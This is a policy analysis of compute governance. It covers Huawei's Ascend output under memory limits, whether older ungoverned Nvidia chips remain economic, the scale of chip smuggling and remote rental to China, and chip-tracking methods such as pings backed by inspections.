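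It is also unclear how much logic Huawei has stacked so far. A teardown found that the lower die of the Kirin 9050 Pro is mostly cache memory and input/output circuits (Downing, 2026, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*). The phone chip therefore shows that Huawei can bond wafers finely enough for a commercial product, but not that it can stack two dense layers of arithmetic circuits.

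Defects are the other difficulty, because LogicFolding bonds whole wafers and a bad die on one wafer can ruin a good die on the other. Epoch AI calculates that about half of two-layer stacks would work with phone-sized dies, but only about 1 percent with dies of 800 square millimetres. With dies of 400 square millimetres, like the 950's, the same calculation gives about 12 percent. Huawei would need far fewer defects, or spare circuits that can replace faulty ones, before a folded Ascend made commercial sense.

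Export controls do not block the first stage of this work, because Chinese companies can still buy the machines that bond and align wafers. Besi, a Dutch maker of one kind of bonding machine, earned 45 percent of its revenue in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. But Huawei will need vertical connections through the silicon for stacks of three or more layers, and the US does control some of the tools that make those connections.

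Huawei intends to practise folding, or stacking logic in layers, on phone chips for several years before it folds an AI chip. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* names the Ascend 990, expected around 2030, as the first folded AI chip. Epoch AI interprets Huawei's roadmap as reaching 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, by Huawei's way of counting. Two layers made on the current process can't exceed about 310 million, so the 2031 target requires a third layer, a denser process or both. Nvidia's Feynman should have stacked logic two years before the 990, on a much denser process.

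### Total output and the memory limit

Epoch AI also forecast how much computing power Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It extended its method for 2026, using estimates that CXMT's HBM production will more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, to 100,000 wafers a month. It assumed that Huawei's share of this output would fall to 65 percent by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers grew. It made a similar calculation for Nvidia using the world's HBM supply.

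On these assumptions, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The uncertainty is wide, but even with Huawei's highest estimate and Nvidia's lowest, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much. The table shows the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
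| Total arithmetic | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Nvidia's advantage in total computing power equals its advantage in memory multiplied by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte. In 2026, nearly all of the overall advantage comes from memory. By 2028, CXMT will have expanded its memory production, and the lower performance of Huawei's chips will account for almost as much of the gap as the memory shortage. Epoch AI concludes that the bottleneck is moving from memory to chip performance.

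财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) gives 4,096 chips and up to 1 million gigabytes of HBM for Huawei's new 960 system, or about 250 GB per chip. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is 256 GB. The two chips would use about the same amount of memory, but Rubin Ultra would do more than nine times as much arithmetic.

For the same reason, launching the 960DT early will add little to the total computing power Huawei can produce. A 960DT does twice as much arithmetic as a 950DT but needs roughly twice as much HBM, so a given supply of memory yields about the same total with either chip. The early launch helps buyers who want faster chips but does little for those who cannot get any.

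The shift to chip performance is partly a choice. Huawei could put less memory on each chip and make more of them, but it would then need more processor dies from SMIC. Measuring output by arithmetic also understates how useful Huawei's chips are to a company that mostly generates long answers. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

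Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2030 output under deliberately optimistic assumptions. It assumed that Chinese memory makers would start 2 million wafers a month, although some outside estimates are only 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. Nvidia will presumably make much more by 2030.

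Even this estimate may be too high, because it considers only memory. Epoch AI assumes the chip would be a 980 with eight times the arithmetic performance of a 950, so Huawei would need to make 3 to 4.5 million of them. On N+4, each would take nearly seven times as much silicon as a 950. If 35 percent of dies worked and one chip in five failed in packaging, Huawei would need about 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026. SMIC will have built more capacity by 2030, and it could halve the number of wafers needed by doubling its yield, but the supply of processor dies could become the limit again.

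### Reasons the gap could close faster

Huawei's executives say that chip-by-chip comparisons miss the point, and some Western analysts partly agree. Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" through larger packages, optical networking and better software, according to The Straits Times. *华为首颗“韬芯片”霸气侧漏* (Shanghai Securities News, 2026) predicts that within two to three years China could partly overtake its rivals in deploying large AI clusters.

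The claim about large systems has some merit, because chips in a cluster of 100,000 spend much of their time waiting for data. Huawei says its connection technology raises such a cluster's speed from 20 to 35 percent of its peak, a 1.75-fold gain. It also cites a simulation that found a 2.75-fold gain, but the baseline there was a cluster of ordinary eight-chip servers, and Nvidia's customers can already buy 72-chip racks. Nvidia also plans to connect 576 Rubin Ultra chips, and possibly 1,152 Feynman chips, into a single fast group. The 960 system that Huawei announced in September has 4,096 chips, down from 15,488 in its earlier plan.

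Software for Huawei's Ascend chips could improve quickly, because Chinese AI companies are short of chips and have a strong reason to get more out of each one. Huawei says that outside developers now make up 61 percent of those working on its CANN software. The possible gain is large but limited. In DeepSeek's 2025 test, the Ascend 910C delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance, although it has 81 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic speed. If better software had raised its performance to 81 percent as well, the 910C would have been about 1.35 times as fast as it was in the test. Huawei can make that gain only once, and Nvidia's software will improve too.

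A Chinese EUV machine would matter more in the long run. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all commercial EUV machines, needed about 18 years to get from its first prototype to chips on sale. The Chinese engineers could be much faster because they are copying a machine that they know works. But they would still have to make their copy reliable enough for mass production, so it probably won't affect the supply of Ascends before 2030.

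AI might speed up chip design. It could help most with LogicFolding, because engineers don't yet have mature tools for dividing a circuit between layers. 第一财经's *华为更新“韬定律”* (2026) lists design tools among the problems that Huawei acknowledges it hasn't solved. AI could also help write the low-level programs that run models on Ascends. Nvidia can use the same methods, though. Better design tools also wouldn't give Huawei more HBM, so AI is likely to affect the quality of Huawei's chips and software more than the number of chips Huawei can make.

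### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of Huawei's production have mostly been too low. McGuire reports that in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei alone was four times as high, matching McGuire's own high case, which he had called very aggressive.

The Commerce Department's forecast also looks too low compared with Huawei's sales figures. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes. At the usual 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 chips, nearly twice the department's estimate for all of 2025. Some of these systems are smaller or date from 2026, so this is only a rough check.

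The low forecasts probably failed because they gave too little weight to Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies and memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled memory to run out in 2026, so that source of error should shrink. But its 1 percent forecast for 2028 leaves out smuggled memory and could be too low if smuggling grows. Epoch AI also considered a case in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply it in 2028. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

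Forecasts have also underestimated how quickly Huawei's best chip would improve. McGuire expected an Ascend better than the H200 to be widely available in about 2028, but that may now happen in 2027.

Forecasts of Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's have been more accurate. McGuire's high case for 2026 and Epoch AI's later estimate both put Huawei's output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei and Nvidia both did better than most people expected, so the record is a reason to expect more and better Ascends than in the central forecasts, but not to expect Huawei to catch up by 2030.

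### Years behind and good enough

Huawei could stay about four years behind Nvidia while the difference in their chips' speed grows. At the end of 2026, Nvidia's Rubin does 33 quadrillion more operations a second than Huawei's 950DT, which runs at 6 percent of Rubin's speed. If Nvidia's Feynman does about 80 quadrillion in 2029 and Huawei's 980 does 16 quadrillion, the difference will be 64 quadrillion, but the 980 will run at 20 percent of Feynman's speed.

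The difference would matter most to an AI developer competing at the frontier. If it could install 10,000 chips, choosing Ascends over Western chips would give it 330 quintillion fewer operations a second in 2026 and 640 quintillion fewer in 2029. Its competitors would use the extra computing power to train larger models.

The outlook is the reverse for a company with a fixed job. Suppose it needs 100 quadrillion operations a second to run a customer service system. At the end of 2026 that takes three Rubins or 50 Ascend 950DTs, and in 2029 it would take two Feynmans or seven Ascend 980s. Choosing Huawei would mean buying 47 extra chips in 2026 but only five in 2029. The job will probably also need less computing power as models become more efficient. A customer like this could stop needing Nvidia's chips while Huawei was still four years behind.

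## Older chips that carry no governance features

A company that needs only a fixed amount of computing power may already own it. Legacy chips compete with governed chips differently from Huawei's Ascends because their owners have already paid for them. An old chip is worth using as long as it earns more than it costs to run, whereas a new governed chip is worth buying only if its earnings also cover its purchase price.

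### Replacing an H100

Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates a 50-megawatt data centre with about 24,000 chips in GB300 racks, which works out to about 2.1 kilowatts per B300. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 costs about $980 a year to run and a B300 about $1,460. If a new B300 costs $40,000 and lasts five years, its purchase price adds $8,000 a year. It would then have to do 9.6 times as much work as an H100 to be worth buying as a replacement.

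No realistic workload gives the B300 that much of an advantage. It has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth. It does 6.75 times as many operations a second, but only if the model can use 4-bit numbers. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that, in Nvidia's benchmark results, the similar B200 trains models 2 to 2.2 times as fast as an H100.

Besides electricity, a data centre pays running costs for space, staff and repairs. The table includes these other costs as a higher price per kilowatt-hour.

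| Running cost per kilowatt-hour | H100, per year | B300, per year | Speed-up the B300 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 (electricity alone) | $980 | $9,500 | 9.6 times |
| $0.25 | $3,100 | $12,600 | 4.1 times |
| $0.50 | $6,100 | $17,100 | 2.8 times |

Keeping the H100 is cheaper in every row for training and for work limited by memory bandwidth, so an owner doing that work would not replace it even with a new chip that had no governance features. At 25 cents, an owner doing 4-bit arithmetic would be better off with a B300 and would accept a governance burden of up to 39 percent.

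Most owners of older chips can keep them and buy new ones as well. For a growing company that needs both, the H100s it already owns hardly affect the governance terms it would accept to get B300s. Older chips mainly reduce the leverage over customers whose computing needs have stopped growing.

### Owners who can sell, or who run out of power

Keeping an H100 has an opportunity cost if it would sell for a high price. Barkr, which values chips for lenders, put the price of a used H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in April 2026. At $25,000, selling 1.6 H100s would pay for one B300, which has 1.5 times their combined memory bandwidth. By the formula 1 − 1/r, the owner would accept a burden of up to 33 percent on work limited by bandwidth, or up to 24 percent on training if a B300 trains about as fast as a B200.

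Some owners can't easily sell. Their export licence may forbid it, or they may have rented the chips out for years ahead. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts through 2028.

A shortage of power also favours replacing old chips with new ones. A 50-megawatt site could hold about 35,700 H100s or 24,000 B300s. The B300s would have 1.6 times as much total memory bandwidth and could do 4.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. If an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, the extra bandwidth alone would be worth about $59,000 an hour, while the purchase price of the B300s works out to about $22,000 an hour.

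In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues that this effect will make old chips nearly worthless. He cites an index in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, are about 25 times as efficient as older ones. Based on the specifications above, they appear to be 1.6 to 4.5 times as efficient, so he probably overstates how quickly the H100 will become uneconomical. His stronger argument is that a used chip needs a building with power and cooling, and the companies that have those are mostly the ones selling old chips.

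When an operator replaces its H100s, it has a strong reason to sell them, because some buyers still have spare power. The chips remain ungoverned after the sale.

### Rents and resale prices in 2026

Kshirsagar also argued that H100 rents had fallen almost to the cost of operating the chips. But at his figure of $2.10 an hour for December 2025, a chip in constant use would bring in about $18,400 a year, roughly six times its running cost with electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

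Rents then rose. The table combines several measures, including prices on the trading platform Ornn, reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and two others from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
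| December 2025 | $2.10 | rental index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | hourly cloud rental | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | completed transactions | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | median advertised price | EconoTimes |

The two October figures differ by almost 30 percent, so the table is only a rough guide to the trend. The one-year contract price is the best evidence of a rise because both of its figures come from the same survey. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for AI agents and a shortage of newer chips. By March, H100s were nearly impossible to rent for any length of time.

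In Ornn's September prices, an H100 cost about half as much to rent as a B200, at $6.75 an hour. A B200 trains about twice as fast, so someone renting chips for training would get about the same work per dollar from either and would have almost no reason to accept a burden on a governed B200. Rental markets tend to produce this result because the owner of an old chip can cut its price until customers come.

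Rents for the oldest chips have fallen. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı 2026) compares median advertised rents in October 2024 and November 2026. Rents for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, but rents for older models fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Rents for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the group came to include more B200s and B300s, which were barely available in October 2024.

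Barkr's index of resale prices reached a record in March 2026, 18 percent above its level in July 2024. The index adjusts for the mix of chips on sale, but Barkr earns its money from lenders who accept chips as collateral, so it benefits if people think prices are stable. Completed sales are also hard to observe. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) cautions that its prices do not come from independently observed transactions.

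Chip prices may already be starting to fall. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply that had appeared in the previous few weeks. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of AI output fell during 2026 while chip rents rose, and that the heaviest business users were slowing their spending the most. Chip rents can't keep rising for long if the work the chips do earns less and less.

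A glut of older chips would weaken the case for governed chips more than a shortage does. If a used H100 cost $10,000, four would cost as much as one B300 and together have 1.7 times its memory bandwidth. A buyer with spare electrical power and work limited by memory bandwidth would choose the H100s even if the B300 came without conditions.

### Failures and working lives

AI chips seem to keep working for years. Microsoft retired its cloud servers with Nvidia's V100 after about seven and a half years, according to Barkr, and retired chips may still work. The A100, released in 2020, still sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in April 2026. According to Barkr, A100s moved from training leading models to running models for customers, and now do low-priority work.

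Accounting schedules point to slightly shorter lives. Amazon, Microsoft and Google extended the write-off period for their servers to six years, and Meta chose five and a half. Amazon later went back to five years for some of its servers, which cut its net income by $677 million in the first nine months of 2025. Longer schedules raise reported profits, which gives companies a reason to overestimate how long chips last.

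While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 220 of them to faults in the chips or their memory. That rate is equivalent to faults in about 9 percent of the chips each year. Some faults probably cleared with a restart, so the share that failed permanently was probably lower. Even if 9 percent failed each year, 62 percent would still be working after five years.

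An H100 installed in 2024 could plausibly run until about 2030, so a buyer that refuses governed chips in 2027 might have several years before it has to replace its existing chips.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's gaming cards are a possible test of whether people pay more for an older product without a restriction. Cards were scarce in 2021, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. In May, it announced the same limit for newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Cards already sold kept their full mining speed, so customers could find the same model with and without the restriction.

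In theory, a miner should have been willing to pay up to about twice as much for an unrestricted card, while a gamer had no reason to pay extra. Sellers advertised older cards as "non-LHR" and asked for more money. But asking prices are weak evidence of what people paid, especially during a shortage when the value of Ethereum was also changing rapidly, so they can't be used to estimate the premium.

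Efforts to defeat the limiter are clearer evidence that miners cared about it. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled it on some RTX 3060s. Independent developers later recovered part of the lost speed on other cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full mining speed on most models. The hacking group Lapsus$, which stole data from Nvidia in February 2022, demanded that the company remove the limiter. The limiter stopped mattering in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining.

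Location verification would not slow a chip down, so most buyers would probably be like the gamers. A few would be like the miners because they have something to hide or fear a foreign government's control. If those few would pay more for an ungoverned chip, other owners would have a reason to sell them their old chips and buy governed ones. The older chips would gradually move to the people the features were meant to constrain.

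### How growth dilutes the old stock

The usual reply to concerns about legacy chips is that they will soon make up a small share of total computing power. Suppose every AI chip sold after a certain date has governance features, and the computing power sold each year grows by a factor of k. If growth has been steady for long enough, the total computing power ever sold also grows by a factor of k each year. The amount sold before that date stays the same, so n years after that date it makes up k^(−n) of the total.

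Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which implies an annual growth factor, k, of about 2.1. Its memory bandwidth estimates imply a k of about 2.0. The table shows how the ungoverned share of computing power would fall at different growth rates.

| Yearly growth (k) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
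|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 2.1 | 48% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |

Chip failures would slightly speed up the decline in legacy chips' share of working computing power. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, that share would be about 8 percent after three years instead of 11 percent. A slowdown in AI spending would matter more. If k dropped to 1.5, the share would fall much more slowly.

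The calculation's weakest assumption is that every new chip has governance features. If only half of new computing power had them, about 55 percent of all computing power sold would still be ungoverned after three years. Firmware updates might bring some older chips under an early form of operating licence, as CNAS suggested, which would reduce the ungoverned share.

A global percentage is also a poor guide to any particular buyer. A company that refuses every governed chip keeps all of its computing power ungoverned, but it falls behind competitors that buy them. Suppose two AI developers start with equal computing power, and one buys governed chips while the other buys nothing. If the first developer's computing power grows by a factor of 2.1 each year, the second will have about 11 percent as much after three years. That gap puts heavy pressure on a company racing to build the best models,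 but none on a customer whose workload stays the same.

### The stock that doesn't shrink

The percentage falls, but the amount stays roughly constant. If Nvidia's shipments also grew by a factor of about 2.1 in earlier years, it will have sold about 44 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, which is 50 times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use less than 0.25 percent of that total.

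Each year of delay adds more chips without governance features than any year before it. The table assumes that every new Nvidia chip has the features from the start of the year shown, and that growth continues at the same rate after 2028.

| Features begin | Ungoverned computing power already sold (H100-equivalents) | Sold in the year just before | Falls to 11% of all computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
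| 2027 | 44 million | 23 million | end of 2029 |
| 2028 | 92 million | 48 million | end of 2030 |
| 2029 | 192 million | 100 million | end of 2031 |
| 2030 | 400 million | 209 million | end of 2032 |

Starting in 2030 instead of 2027 would delay the fall to 11 percent by only three years, but it would leave nine times as much ungoverned computing power in the world. Much of it would be in American data centres, whose owners the US government can regulate directly. The increase matters most for chips abroad, which a government would have to find and inspect.

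Older chips can also become more useful as AI methods improve. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halves each year, then after three years the same chips could train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. Better methods would then offset most of the effect of growth for anyone who only wants to reach today's standard.

Announcing a start date in advance would probably increase the number of chips sold without governance features. Buyers who dislike the features would have a reason to buy early, as Chinese buyers of high-bandwidth memory did before the December 2024 deadline, although Nvidia's limited supply would restrict how much they could buy. If they moved a quarter of their 2028 orders into 2027, the world would have 117 million H100-equivalents of ungoverned chips when the features began in 2028, instead of 92 million.

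## Smuggled and remotely rented frontier chips

A B300 smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen runs as fast as one that Nvidia delivered legally. The Western lead over Huawei therefore gives a seller of governed chips no advantage over the grey market, which also sells Western chips. A bigger lead may even make the problem worse by raising what Chinese buyers will pay smugglers. Governed and smuggled chips still differ in price, warranty, technical support, how many a buyer can get, and legal risk.

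### What smugglers charge

When two chips perform equally well, r is the ratio of their prices. Some of the best evidence on grey-market prices comes from a mid-2025 Financial Times report, republished as *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. The newspaper reviewed sales contracts and estimated that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months. It reported that a server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan in July, about 50 percent more than a similar server cost in the United States. An r of 1.5 gives a largest burden of 33 percent.

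The same servers had cost more than 4 million yuan in mid-May. The July premium implies an American price of 2 million to 2.3 million yuan, so r in May was at least 1.7 and the largest burden was at least 42 percent. Prices fell as more servers reached China, which reduced the leverage of a seller of governed chips by about nine percentage points in two months, even though the chips had not changed.

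The price also leaves out some of the cost of buying illegally. Nvidia called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition" and said it supports only authorised products. A buyer might also pay a dealer who never delivers. The table adds these costs one at a time. It assumes a 10 percent chance that the buyer loses the money and a failure rate of 9 percent a year, the upper limit suggested by Meta's experience with H100s. At that rate, an unreplaced smuggled chip would do about 80 percent as much work over five years as a legal one under warranty.

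| Terms for the smuggled chip | r | Largest burden |
|---|---|---|
| Same price as the legal chip | 1.0 | none |
| 50% more expensive | 1.5 | 33% |
| Also a 10% chance of losing the money | 1.67 | 40% |
| Also no replacement for failed chips | 2.08 | 52% |

The last row is probably too high, because few warranties last five years and many of the faults Meta counted may have cleared with a restart.

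Some buyers may pay no premium. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. A new H100 costs $30,000 to $40,000, so if most of the 56 were H100s, these buyers paid a normal price. But the sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts, so the price of any single item is unreliable.

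Small orders also understate r for large buyers. A university that wants ten chips can probably get them at the going rate, but a developer that wants 50,000 would push the price up and have to deal with many sellers who each have limited stock. The grey market is therefore a much better outside option for the university than for the developer.

These figures matter most for proposals to sell governed chips to some Chinese customers, which Aarne, Fist and Withers considered. A cloud company in Germany can buy Nvidia chips legally, so it has little reason to deal with smugglers. A dealer in Southeast Asia might buy a server at the American price and resell it in China for 50 percent more. A location check that stops the resale would remove the dealer's whole profit, so buyers like this will refuse governed chips on almost any terms. The governance features are partly meant to drive them out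 of the market.

### How many chips reach China

Smugglers don't publish sales figures, so every estimate starts from the fraction that somebody noticed.

| Estimate | Period | Range | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | about 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
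| Figure cited by CSET, October 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | none given | over 450,000 chips |

The first estimate comes from a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025). They combined news reports and other public evidence in a probabilistic model. As one check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS, 2025). Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That total could be too high, because several brokers may have advertised the same chips, or too low, because the search covered only three sites and many sellers presumably don't advertise.

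Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and investigative reporting, which documented nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, and then added an allowance for undetected smuggling. The bottom of its 90 percent confidence interval, 290,000, is about the same as the documented amount. A total that low would mean that investigators and journalists had found nearly all the smuggling, which seems unlikely, though some of the "missing" chips may have gone somewhere other than China. The documented amount alone equals about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained legally or made itself.

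The two estimates use different units but are roughly compatible. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites the figure of over 450,000 chips. The other estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about 1.5 per chip, which is plausible for a mixture of H100s and B200s. The two figures may share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

Customs records offer a more independent check on smuggling through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 80,000 chips. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that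 only pass through a port, but a sixfold difference in one product is hard to explain that way.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. They amount to three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. If Nvidia's sales grew steadily, it had sold roughly 21 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips are only about 3 percent of that total, so an exporter could track 97 percent of its chips perfectly and still miss all the smuggled ones.

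### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. But Quartz reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the smuggling was "a fact". More than 70 distributors were openly advertising restricted chips at the time, many promising delivery within weeks.

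Huang gave up that position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the committee's chairman (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer" (AP, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

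Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That would be more than 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. Senators also questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about his relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He said he didn't believe she was a spy and had given her no confidential information.

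Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia's chips typically arrive inside finished computers, which can stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and the inspectors came to believe that Megaspeed did not want them to look in every box. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) dates that decision to June 2025, although Huang had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but the Justice Department is still investigating.

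The case shows that a seller can learn little from visits alone. Nvidia had permission to look around a suspicious customer's premises and a strong commercial reason to keep the relationship, but it still could not establish where the chips were. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had since introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate its chips.

### Renting instead of smuggling

A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. The renter gets the same performance and pays no smuggling premium, and the data centre deals with warranties and repairs. If the operator's profit makes renting 20 percent more expensive than owning, r is 1.2, and the renter would accept a burden of only 17 percent to own governed chips. The renter's data leaves China and the operator can end the contract, but renting was probably still the best ungoverned option for many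 companies.

It was also easier to do legally. Chips going to Chinese-owned companies abroad have required a licence since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, many exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese companies used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. BIS confirmed the requirement on 31 May 2026, but a Singaporean company could still buy the chips for itself and rent them to Chinese customers.

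Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Combining that with Epoch AI's smuggling figures suggests that remotely rented chips account for very roughly 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, although the two estimates cover different dates.

The November 2026 rule closes much of this route by requiring licences for chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from embargoed countries. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media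 companies use to choose what to show people.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. That is enough to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of users, but too little to train a leading model. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3, more than 20 times the limit. Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing one system between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts of computing power from several unrelated operators. That might work for running finished models, but not for a large training run, which needs fast connections between chips.

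BIS reviews these licence applications case by case, so it could approve some on the condition that the data centre keeps governance features working. Location verification would add little, because a rented chip in Johor is where its owner said it would be. Attestation would be more useful, because BIS could compare the computing power that customers' jobs used with the amount the licence allowed. It would not reveal who was behind a job, so the data centre would still have to check whether a customer with an address in Dubai belonged to a Chinese parent company, as the rule requires.

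The rule also puts pressure on governments. It requires licences for most exports to Malaysia and four other countries, and BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The licence requirement may send new customers to the grey market, since a Malaysian company facing a long wait for a licence now has a reason to look for chips elsewhere. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures.

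### Pings backed by inspections

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability of methods for finding diverted chips. They concluded that the best system would send timed messages, or pings, to every chip and follow up suspicious results with physical inspections.

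Inspections and pings make up for each other's weaknesses. An inspector can confirm that a particular chip is in a particular room, but visits cost about as much for the thousandth data centre as for the first. Pings cost very little for each extra chip and can run every day, so inspectors can use them to decide where to go. CSET judged pings more robust than inventory software and video or mail-in inspections. Satellite positioning would not work well because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

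Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen would initially let each company choose its own method, and have BIS decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. They also want a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to know where every chip should be, even after several resales. According to Huang, Nvidia often loses track of chips after the first sale, and each later owner knows only its own customer. To avoid conflicts of interest, the three would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, since Nvidia would otherwise be checking on customers who bring it billions of dollars.

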